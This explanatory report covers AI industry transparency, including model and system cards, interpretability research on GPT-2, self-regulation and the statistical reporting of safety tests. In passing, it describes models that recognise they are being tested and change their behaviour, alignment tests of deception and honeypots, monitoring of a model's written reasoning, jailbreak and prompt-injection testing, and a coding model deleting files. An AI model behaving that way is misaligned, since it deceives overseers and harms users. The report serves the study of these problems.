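# AI transparency in industry: disclosure practices, interpretability benchmarks and the record of self-regulation

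## What transparency, interpretability and self-regulation mean

In the AI industry, transparency means making information about a model, or the company behind it, available to people outside that company. Most of the models at issue are foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and that customers put to many uses, from chatbots to coding tools. Companies publish documents about these models when they release them, and some of the documents now include evidence from interpretability, the research field that studies the computations inside a model. Until recently, hardly any laws specified what companies had to publish, so companies set their own rules, which is called self-regulation.

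### Three things called transparency

People use "transparency" for at least three kinds of openness. The first concerns a company's conduct, such as what it pays the workers who label its data, how often it suspends accounts for misuse, and whether employees can report a danger without losing their jobs. The second concerns a model's properties, such as its size, its training data and its results on safety tests. The third concerns what a company tells the people using its product, who may want to know whether a machine wrote the reply or whether the company will train future models on the conversation. A company can do well on one kind and badly on the others, for example by labelling every chatbot answer as machine-made but publishing nothing about where its training data came from.

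*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) points out that some readers want to know about the model, some about the whole system around it and some about the corporation, and that a benchmark score useful to a researcher will mean little to most investors. Companies also disclose some information only in private, for example in confidential briefings that may help a regulator but don't inform journalists or customers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes voluntary commitments and recent laws as increasingly focused on private disclosure.

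### Why a company can publish a great deal and still not know how its model works

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. It is needed because developers train language models rather than programming them line by line. In ordinary software, a programmer can point to the line of code responsible for a given action. The developer of a language model writes a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

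A company could publish its model's architecture, data sources, energy use and hundreds of pages of test results, and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores companies on 100 points of disclosure, none of which concerns whether the developer can explain what happens inside its model.

More testing does not show how a model reaches its answers. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give the same answers on every test through different computations, one using a method that also works in new situations and the other using a shortcut that fails in them. These tests are black-box methods because they use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its internals.

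Asking the model does not help much either. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic researchers found no evidence inside their model Claude of a calculation it had described running. Some experts are not troubled by this lack of understanding, because human minds are opaque too and people rely on one another every day. That may be a reason to tolerate not knowing how models produce their answers, but it does not explain how they do so.

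### The documents

The model card is the oldest of the documents now in common use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face-analysis systems already in use made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, so the card centred on test results broken down by group. Its nine sections ran from the model's details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. Its intended readers included policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions.

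The proposal noted that the section on training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and said that companies need not reveal proprietary training techniques. It included interpretability only as an optional extra.

The sample cards described a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, each with a single job. For foundation models, which have many uses, developers began publishing a longer document, the system card, that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers use the two terms loosely, so the label is a poor guide to the contents. The bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists "system cards" from Anthropic and OpenAI and "model cards" from Google and Mistral for the same sort of product. A technical report is closer to a research paper and describes how the developer built and trained the model and how the model performed.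 Not every major model has one. Meta published none for Llama 4, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, including models it has yet to build, whereas cards and technical reports describe existing models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A framework consists largely of promises, so outsiders can check the company's later conduct against it.

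Incident reports describe failures and misuse after release. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which Allison-Hope and Wallace discuss, covered threats that the company had disrupted and that no test before release could have revealed. One was a domestic surveillance system in Mali monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards.

Some developers also make their models open by letting anyone download the weights. Stanford HAI distinguishes this from transparency, which requires a company to disclose significant information about its practices. Weights come with no list of the books, conversations or other models' outputs used in training. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all released weights, but Stanford HAI calls all three "quite opaque". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a card for downloadable models that prioritizes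 a model's origins over its abilities. It would list data sources, feedback from other AI systems during training, and any distillation, which means training on another model's outputs.

Downloadable weights give outsiders white-box access, meaning that anyone with the hardware can run the model, record its internals and change them. Much of the public research on interpretability depends on this access.

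### Inside a model, by way of one sentence

A language model given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should complete it with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the apple. The example sentence comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores methods for locating a computation inside a model. The task goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied it in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by current standards.

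GPT-2 small splits the sentence into tokens, here mostly whole words, and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. The lists pass through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both read the lists and add to them. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position, "to", into a score for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

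Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds "Mary" by identifying the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. They traced these steps to particular attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others, acting at the final position, steer attention away from both occurrences of "John". The "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name. Including several supporting groups, the explanation covers 26 of the model's 144 heads. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular task, as these do.

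The evidence for a circuit comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation and observes the effect on the output. To test whether one head matters for the answer "Mary", the researcher runs the model on the Mary and John sentence, then on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave an apple to". The researcher then repeats the first run with that head's activation copied in from the second. If the head matters, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" should shrink. This method, called activation patching, has an advantage over setting the head to zero because the head only takes values that a real input would produce.

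Researchers test a whole circuit in a similar way, by replacing everything outside it and measuring its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour. In this case, the replacements were average activations from sentences with unrelated names. The 26 heads did much better than a simpler candidate circuit but failed Wang and colleagues' most demanding check. When the researchers disabled the name movers, "backup" heads took over the copying, so removing a component can make it look less important than it is. The explanation also covers only attention heads, although the model could not do the task at all once the researchers disabled every MLP after the first layer.

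A head is a fairly large unit, and researchers often want to know which concept an activation represents. A single neuron rarely shows this clearly, because it tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean something only in combination. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for a feature: its activity should predict the presence of the concept, and changing it should change the related behaviour.

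The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features. An encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − decoder(*z*)‖² + λ Σ|*zᵢ*|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in *z*, so most entries end up at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. One widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 small expands 768 numbers into 24,576 features. Software then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it most.

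Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, applied that autoencoder to 300 sentences of the Mary and John type. GPT-2 small wrote the correct name in 79.7% of them. Wang and colleagues had found that the model ranked "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time, but that is an easier standard, since the model may rank a third word above both. One feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", stood out on the failures. It barely activated unless the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those sentences, compared with 7.5% of the sentences with other objects.

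Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested the obvious explanation, that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names, by removing the feature's contribution from the activations. If this explanation were right, accuracy on the "keys" sentences should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. Had they relied only on the feature's label and its correlation with the errors, they would have published a persuasive explanation that their own intervention did not support.

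### Self-regulation

Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body. It usually has three parts: a rule, a way to monitor whether companies follow it, and a consequence for breaking it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires, and it often contains a rule without monitoring or consequences.

The missing parts matter more for some promises than for others. If a company promises to publish a system card with every major release, anyone can check whether the card appears. If it promises to test each model for knowledge of biological weapons before its own staff start using it, only insiders can see whether the test took place. In both cases, the only consequence of breaking the promise may be bad publicity.

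The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. It defines "frontier" models as those that outperform all models that have been in wide use for at least a year. As of mid-2025, its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and required new members to show a "proven commitment to AI safety and security". The Forum identifies best practices, supports research and helps companies share safety information with each other, governments, academics and civil society. It focuses mainly on severe risks, such as chemical, biological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats, and largely leaves out training data and energy use. Its *Our mission* page mentions neither inspections of members nor penalties. Members fund the Forum through fees and their representatives sit on its board, so the firms it would have to discipline also govern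 it. The Forum can help write rules, but each company is left to enforce them itself.

When a developer includes evidence about a model's internals in a system card, readers need some reason to believe it, as with any other disclosure. They usually cannot repeat the experiment, because the weights of the strongest commercial models are secret. Interpretability benchmarks offer a partial substitute. Their builders test a method on cases where they already know the right answer (the ground truth). Sometimes they deliberately train a behaviour into a model (a planted behaviour) and check whether the method finds it. A good score makes the method's findings somewhat more credible when it is applied to a deployed model, meaning one that customers, the public or the developer's own staff are using.

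Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish such findings. Stanford HAI attributes current practice mainly to how far each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and much less to industry-wide incentives. Amodei suggested in 2025 that the law should make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making the tests themselves compulsory because it was not yet clear what a law should require. He had a stake in the matter, since Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, but the distinction is useful because a government can require a company to report what it knows about a model's internals well before it can require an adequate level of understanding.

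## Deciding what to disclose and writing the system card

By release day, a developer has recorded more test results, design decisions and known faults than outsiders would want to read. To choose sensibly which to disclose, its staff need to know who will read the system card and what each reader has to decide.

### The readers and their decisions

A person using a chatbot decides whether to trust its answer about a medicine, or whether to paste in a private letter. A business customer decides whether to build a product on the model, which tasks to keep away from it and what checks to add. Researchers choose which dangers to study, and want to know whether they could reproduce a published test result. Allison-Hope and Wallace also describe investors who decide where to put capital, governments that make and enforce policy, and civil society organisations that need facts about a company's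 effects on people to argue for those people's rights.

One document can't serve every audience well. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft the non-profit released for testing in July, includes a table matching eight kinds of company document with six audiences. It rates model and system cards as primary reading for regulators, business customers and developers, insurers, and safety researchers. The rating is one step lower for investors and civil society.

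The table has no column for ordinary users. That seems right for system cards, since hardly any users read one before asking a model a question, and warnings meant for them belong in the product, next to the answer. Investors mostly need information about the company rather than about one model. According to Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, they want to know how a company oversees AI risk, where it sees an advantage and how it compares with competitors. That information fits better in annual reports than in system cards.

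### Materiality and the five principles

In accounting, a report must contain all material information. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. Partnership on AI takes this definition from existing reporting standards and distinguishes financial materiality, which concerns investors and lenders, from impact materiality, which concerns readers who want to know about effects on people, society and the environment.

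The draft covers financial, sustainability and responsible AI reports. Applying it to system cards takes a small adjustment because their main readers are customers, regulators and researchers. If a coding model wrongly deletes files in one of every 200 long jobs, that fact is material, because a customer who knew it would keep backups or withhold permission to delete. A two-point difference between two runs of a school mathematics test is immaterial because it wouldn't change anyone's plans. A developer that mentions the deletions only on page 140, between tables of results like the mathematics scores, still fails the standard, because the definition covers obscuring information as well as omitting it. Partnership on AI tells companies to disregard any item in a reporting standard that would produce immaterial information, since unnecessary detail hides what matters.

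The weakness of materiality is that the company decides what counts as material. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which US companies use to announce significant events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Companies also use these filings to announce deals and products, so some tilt towards good news is natural, but it is hard to believe that AI gave investors so little to worry about. Paul Atkins, who chairs the US Securities and Exchange Commission, believes investors can rely on the existing principles-based rules and has warned against prescriptive requirements for each new development, as quoted in the D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025).

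System cards can combine a fixed list with a materiality test. The list would set which subjects every card must address, even if the answer is "we do not disclose this", and materiality would determine how much detail each subject gets. A proposed US law, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, leans towards this approach. According to Alston & Bird's summary, the Federal Trade Commission would have to write rules requiring developers to publish an overview of their training data, the model's intended uses and known limitations, its version history, the languages it supports and a summary of its test results. Fully open-source models would be exempt, which is odd because some of their developers publish little about their data.

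Materiality governs what goes in. For the quality of what goes in, Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow five principles from sustainability reporting, a field in which both have worked for decades. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope has it as a client.) In a system card they come to something like this:

- **Comparability:** the developer uses standard topics and formats, so that a customer can set one company's card beside another's.
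- **Consistency:** it runs the same tests in the same way from one version to the next, and explains any change.
- **Timeliness:** the card appears when customers are deciding, which in practice means on release day.
- **Clarity:** the intended reader can find and understand the part that bears on the decision.
- **Accuracy:** each statement is precise about which version of the model it describes.

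Writing an accurate system card is hard because the "model" on release day may exist in several configurations. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of OpenAI's flagship for biological misuse. SecureBio tested variants with the same weights and different safeguards. With the system-level filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The claim "the model refuses such requests" would therefore have been true of one configuration and false of another on the same day, so a card has to name the configuration it describes.

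Partnership on AI's own list of principles includes verifiability, which the five lack. Even an accurate figure can be useless to a regulator who cannot check it. This problem begins with how developers report the statistics from their tests.

### What to hold back

Companies give four main reasons for withholding information: trade secrets, the risk of misuse, litigation and cost. Each is strong for some details and weak for others, so it helps to ask how much of an item a developer can publish before the reason applies.

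| Item | Main reader and decision | Usual reason for withholding | Where the reason is strong or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customers judging copyright and privacy exposure; researchers checking whether test questions were in the data | Trade secrets, litigation | Strong for the exact mixture and filtering; weak for sources and how the company collected them |
| Compute | Governments deciding which developers a law covers | Trade secrets | Weak for a rounded total; stronger for details of the hardware setup |
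| Capabilities | Customers choosing a model | Cost | Weak, since the developer has usually run the tests already |
| Risks | Governments, insurers and safety researchers judging how dangerous the model is | Misuse, litigation | Strong for test questions and attack methods; weak for overall results |
| Safeguards | Customers deciding what protection to add | Misuse | Strong for the workings of a filter; weak for its existence and failure rate |
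| Usage rules | Customers and users deciding whether a use is allowed | Rarely any | Weak |
| Known limits | Customers deciding which tasks need human review | Litigation | Weak |
| Developer's own use of AI in research | Governments judging how fast capabilities may advance | Trade secrets | Strong against publishing research methods; weak against a confidential report |

Training data is the most contested disclosure. Stanford HAI found that IBM was the only company that gave outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data, and the only one that gave external parties such as auditors access to it. Disclosure is therefore possible, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, so it loses less by being open than OpenAI or Google would.

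Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition of open-source software. A data recipe gives enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a comparable system. These companies had already given competitors a finished model, but the recipe would also help a rival train the next one, so commercial secrecy explains part of the omission. Copyright suits probably explain much of the rest. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that had no shareholders to protect and released the weights, data and training code for the national model it trained.

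Litigation risk is an awkward reason to give in public for withholding information from customers, because shareholders may need to know about the same risk. Partnership on AI suggests that companies consider disclosing liabilities to investors, including infringement of intellectual property in training data.

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold details that would give someone a method. Publishing SecureBio's prompts could help an attacker, but disclosing that one variant answered them, and that OpenAI then fixed it, would be of little use to one. Cost is a fair objection from a small company, and Partnership on AI accepts that disclosures should reflect a company's size and its exposure to AI. The objection is hard to take seriously from a developer that has already produced a hundred pages of results.

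The last row of the table, on the automation of AI research, is the newest. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could advance faster than outsiders expect, and a fault in one model could pass to the next. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a policy framework from August, would have developers report on the automation of their research every quarter and after any material change. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) covered the group's push for such a requirement in October, while a federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

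These filings would go to the government, so officials could learn how much research a company has automated without revealing its methods to rivals. That answers the trade-secret objection reasonably well. But customers and independent researchers would still see only what the company chooses to put in its system card, and companies have so far included little.

### The parts of a system card

The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, shows how much space each subject received. The card opens on page 4 with a two-page safety overview, followed on page 6 by a section on data and training. The section on internal deployment, meaning use of the model by OpenAI's own staff, starts on page 7, as does the section after it. Training data and internal deployment, two of the hardest items in the table above, therefore share less than two pages.

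The tests begin with model safety, which covers how the model handles dangerous or sensitive requests, including those from users under 18. Robustness tests come next and cover jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The short sections that follow, on health advice and hallucinations (made-up facts), end on page 20.

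The next section is long and covers alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developer and users intend. In one test, OpenAI gave the model a broken search tool, a situation in which a model might pretend to have searched. Another test included a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden opportunity, in the middle of difficult hacking problems. Two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, contributed evaluations. The section on monitorability, from page 43 to page 71, covers whether an overseer could catch misconduct by watching the model, including by reading the reasoning it writes down. OpenAI's assessment of severe risks, which it calls "preparedness", comes after both sections.

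Alignment and monitorability fill about 50 of the first 70 pages, which are very useful to a safety researcher. Only part of page 6 covers where the training data came from, which a hospital's lawyer might want to know.

OpenAI reordered the system card for its next flagship. In *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, the preparedness assessment comes directly after the section on internal deployment, so a regulator reaches the severe risks much sooner. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. It also rated Astra, but not the cheaper Sol, High for AI self-improvement. That last rating describes what Astra can do in tests. It doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research Astra actually does, which Americans for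 Responsible Innovation wants companies to report.

The GPT-6.2 card also opens with a change log. Online cards need one because a company can edit a web page after customers have relied on it, and without a record of the edits nobody can tell what the card contained on release day.

With little effort, a developer could also include a dated statement that it followed its own safety framework before release and a timetable of outside testing. Anthropic has proposed making the statement compulsory, along with naming a responsible corporate officer and keeping old versions of the framework for at least five years. The timetable helps readers judge how seriously to take the testing. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, got revised versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. That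 schedule left time to fix the fault SecureBio found in the early variant, but would have left very little to fix a problem discovered in the last week.

### Setting one card beside another

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards for competing models, containing about 476,000 words, to compare them as a careful customer might. Their project, Free Systems, aimed to condense each release onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, roughly two hours' reading.

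Differences in content make system cards harder to compare than differences in length do. Some consist largely of capability benchmarks, while others focus on safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. Some report dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful. Two companies can each publish long tables of scores with very few tests in common. Even scores on a shared benchmark may not be comparable, because one company may have let its model reason for longer, run only a subset of the questions or given the model different tools.

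Campsie and colleagues don't attribute all of this to evasion. Developers often invent tests because the existing ones no longer measure what worries them. Models now score so close to the maximum on several familiar benchmarks that small differences mean little, but scores on a harder replacement can't be compared with those of earlier models. A developer can ease this problem by running both the old and new tests for one release, so that readers can relate the two sets of scores.

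Some properties cannot be compared at all. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", but no shared benchmark can settle that claim. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, as Anthropic has acknowledged in its own reporting, so two models with the same score may behave differently outside the test.

The list of tests changes even within one company. OpenAI published two more documents within eight weeks of the September card. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is an update dated 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, came out on 26 October. The table shows which tests had their own heading.

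| Test | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (early October) | GPT-6.1 Terra (late October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Jailbreaks over several turns of conversation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe handling of requests when acting as an agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Declining to exploit a honeypot | Yes | No | Yes |
| MentalHealthBench | No | Yes | Yes |

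The September card also had a test called "coding deception", while the October card had one called "blocker deception" instead. OpenAI may have run the tests whose headings are missing and reported the results in a broader section. The documents also cover different models, and a test of hacking restraint matters less for a model that is weak at hacking. Still, a customer switching between these models has to work out which results carry over. A one-line explanation under each dropped or renamed test would save readers that work and remove the suspicion that the developer dropped a test because the model did badly on it.

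### A narrow card with useful figures

A system card is easier to judge when the model performs only one task. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms already use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Classifiers are meant to detect abuse images that nobody has identified before.

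Engineers choosing a tool to detect child sexual abuse images typically couldn't find out which detection method the vendor used. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, some vendors train on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined method can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

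The model card that OpenAI (2026) published on release day has sections on the classifier's data, training, results by demographic group and known limitations. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, with help from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so an engineer can tell which of the two methods the company chose.

A classifier for abusive images can be judged by its precision, the share of flagged images that really are abusive, and its recall, the share of abusive images that it flags. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones, which would mean higher precision at about the same recall.

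Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still catch about 200, so precision would rise from 20% to about 38%. Precision improves by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, whatever the starting numbers. OpenAI also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but this restates the same finding and adds no further evidence.

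A platform can use this to plan its staffing, and a smaller queue also spares reviewers from looking at distressing images unnecessarily. However, the ratio compares the classifier only with OpenAI's earlier tool, so another vendor's customer can't use it to decide whether to switch. It also doesn't show absolute precision, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%. Readers have to check the card's detail on precision and recall for that.

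Early partners also reported results, but their figures measure different things. The company fal found that reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is recall for one kind of material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That figure depends partly on the company's own rules for banning people, so it does not mean that precision was 25%.

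The most important numbers in the card are less favorable. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to recall by race. The main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images of children tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, between two and a half and four times the rate for the other groups.

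A platform that knows this can keep user reports and hash matching running alongside the classifier, rather than treating an unflagged image as cleared. It can also lower the score at which the classifier flags an image, which would miss fewer children but raise more false alarms. Lowering the threshold only for Black children would be harder, because the platform would first need another system to guess each child's race. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap carries over to real uploads only if the test images resemble them, and that US racial categories are a poor stand-in for physical appearance.

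Readers of the card cannot tell whether a competitor's classifier would protect Black children better, because the other vendors publish nothing comparable. Because OpenAI was candid, it is now the only company with an embarrassing number attached to its name. Rodriguez and colleagues identify fear of criticism and liability as a major obstacle to disclosure, and this case shows why that fear is rational for each company acting alone. But it is a poor reason for the whole field to withhold results, because customers cannot work around a gap that every vendor conceals.

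ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from an organisation that supplies free safety software, explains that OpenAI restricts use to approved applicants who can review flagged images and report them to the National Center. Review is needed because high-confidence flags had 72% precision at one partner. More than a quarter of those flags would be wrong or would concern something other than new abuse material, and automatic reporting would refer innocent people to the police.

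### Late, missing and thin cards

Lateness is the easiest disclosure failure to spot, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date its system card was published. Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late, according to Stanford HAI, and British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments to release them. A late card may be complete but still be published too late to inform customers who have already built products on the model and users who have already shared private information with it. Labelling a release "preview" or "experimental" doesn't change this if the public can use it.

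A missing document is easy to notice, as with the technical report that Meta never published for Llama 4. It helps to ask which questions its absence leaves unanswered. A customer may not need to know how a developer trained a model, but researchers trying to explain a strange result often do.

Missing sections take more effort to find, because a reader has to know what ought to be there. Stanford HAI describes the whole industry as opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the resulting effects on society. A card can also include a heading and disclose little under it, as the page or so on data in the GPT-6 Astra card suggests. The quickest check is to go through a list like the one in the table of items and look for a specific fact under each heading, such as a named data source or a failure rate.

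Some developers had almost no earlier documentation to build on. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind. Earlier Grok models had been in public use for years.

### Whether a longer card is a better one

People online use the page counts of system cards as a rough ranking of how open each company is. A very low count is somewhat informative. A developer that has run dozens of tests on a powerful model can't describe them properly in a few pages, so a very short card means the developer either tested little or is withholding results.

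Beyond that point, length indicates very little about how useful a card is. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index of 28 cards, puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, close to the average for the system cards in the index, but those words are spread so unevenly that some readers get almost nothing. Extra pages can also be there to protect the company legally. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a close reading published four days after the model's release, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect. He was able to skip them because he reads nearly every such card and knows what is normal, unlike a hospital or a small software company.

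Arranging the card in layers is better than cutting detail that researchers need. The first two or three pages can give each kind of reader the few facts most likely to change a decision, including the worst result, with a page reference for each. The full tests can follow at whatever length they require. For the classifier, the first page would include the 61.3% figure.

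## Reporting test results so that outsiders can check them

Suppose a developer reports in its system card that a model scored 60% on a biology test. The test may have had 20 questions or 2,000. The model may have answered each question once, or ten times with only the best answer counting. The developer may have tested the product that customers use, or a version without its safeguards. A reader who doesn't know these things can't tell whether 60% is a high score, or whether it really differs from a rival's 70%.

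| Detail to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer tested an early version and released a different one |
| Safeguards on or off | Refusals make a capable model look incapable |
| Prompts and tools | One model had web search and another did not |
| Attempts per task | More attempts produce more successes |
| Number of tasks | On a short test, luck can move the score a long way |
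| Uncertainty | Readers mistake noise for a difference |
| Human baseline | Nobody can tell whether 44% is worse or better than an expert |
| Overlap between training data and test | The model remembered the answers |
| Who ran the test | The tester had an interest in the result |

Omitting these details can make a score misleadingly high or low. A developer wants a high score on a coding test, so it may be tempted to allow many attempts and not mention them. On a test of weapons knowledge, a low score suits the developer better, and it can easily get one by leaving the safeguards on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, describe this as a known form of selective reporting, because the model looks less dangerous than it would be if someone got around the safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that it tested the model as an agent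 without the extra safeguards it uses in production, and that it ran a test of covert influence campaigns on a variant with reduced safety training.

### Twenty questions and ten attempts

A model that gets 12 questions right out of 20 has scored 60%, but a different 20 questions of the same difficulty might have produced 10 or 14. The Wilson method gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well. With *p* as the share of successes, *n* as the number of questions and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is

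(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

A model that gets 12 out of 20 test questions right scores 60%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) of about 39% to 78%. A second model that gets 15 right scores 75%, with an interval of 53% to 89%, so its 15-point lead is weak evidence that it is better. With 120 right out of 200, the score is still 60%, but the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%.

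In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported runs on its hardest simulated company network, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but even that perfect score is compatible with an underlying success rate as low as 76%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Reporting only "92%" would have hidden the fact that the missing run was not a failure. An older model, included as a control, failed every time. The 76% figure accounts only for chance on that one network, and more runs on it would not show how the models do on others.

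A test result can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. If a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A developer could truthfully describe the task as "solved" based on ten attempts, or as one the model usually fails based on single attempts.

That calculation applies to a single task. A model that averages 20% across a whole benchmark might solve a fifth of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, so ten attempts at each task would still yield 20%. Readers need both the single-attempt and ten-attempt rates, or the results for each task. The single-attempt rate suits a customer who will use the first answer, while the ten-attempt rate is better for judging the danger from an attacker, who can keep trying.

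*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan opened in December 2026, includes results from a competition the company ran in November. In the competition, 4,508 people tried to make AI models break their rules. About 2.8% of their 5.7 million messages worked, but 1,179 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. A press officer could accurately report either percentage.

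### Answers the model has already seen

Benchmark questions circulate online, and developers train models on text from the internet. If the training data included the questions and answers, which researchers call train-test overlap, a model can score well through memorization. A developer can look for overlap by searching the training data for passages from the test, or by comparing the model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones of similar difficulty. Outsiders can't do the search because they don't have the training data.

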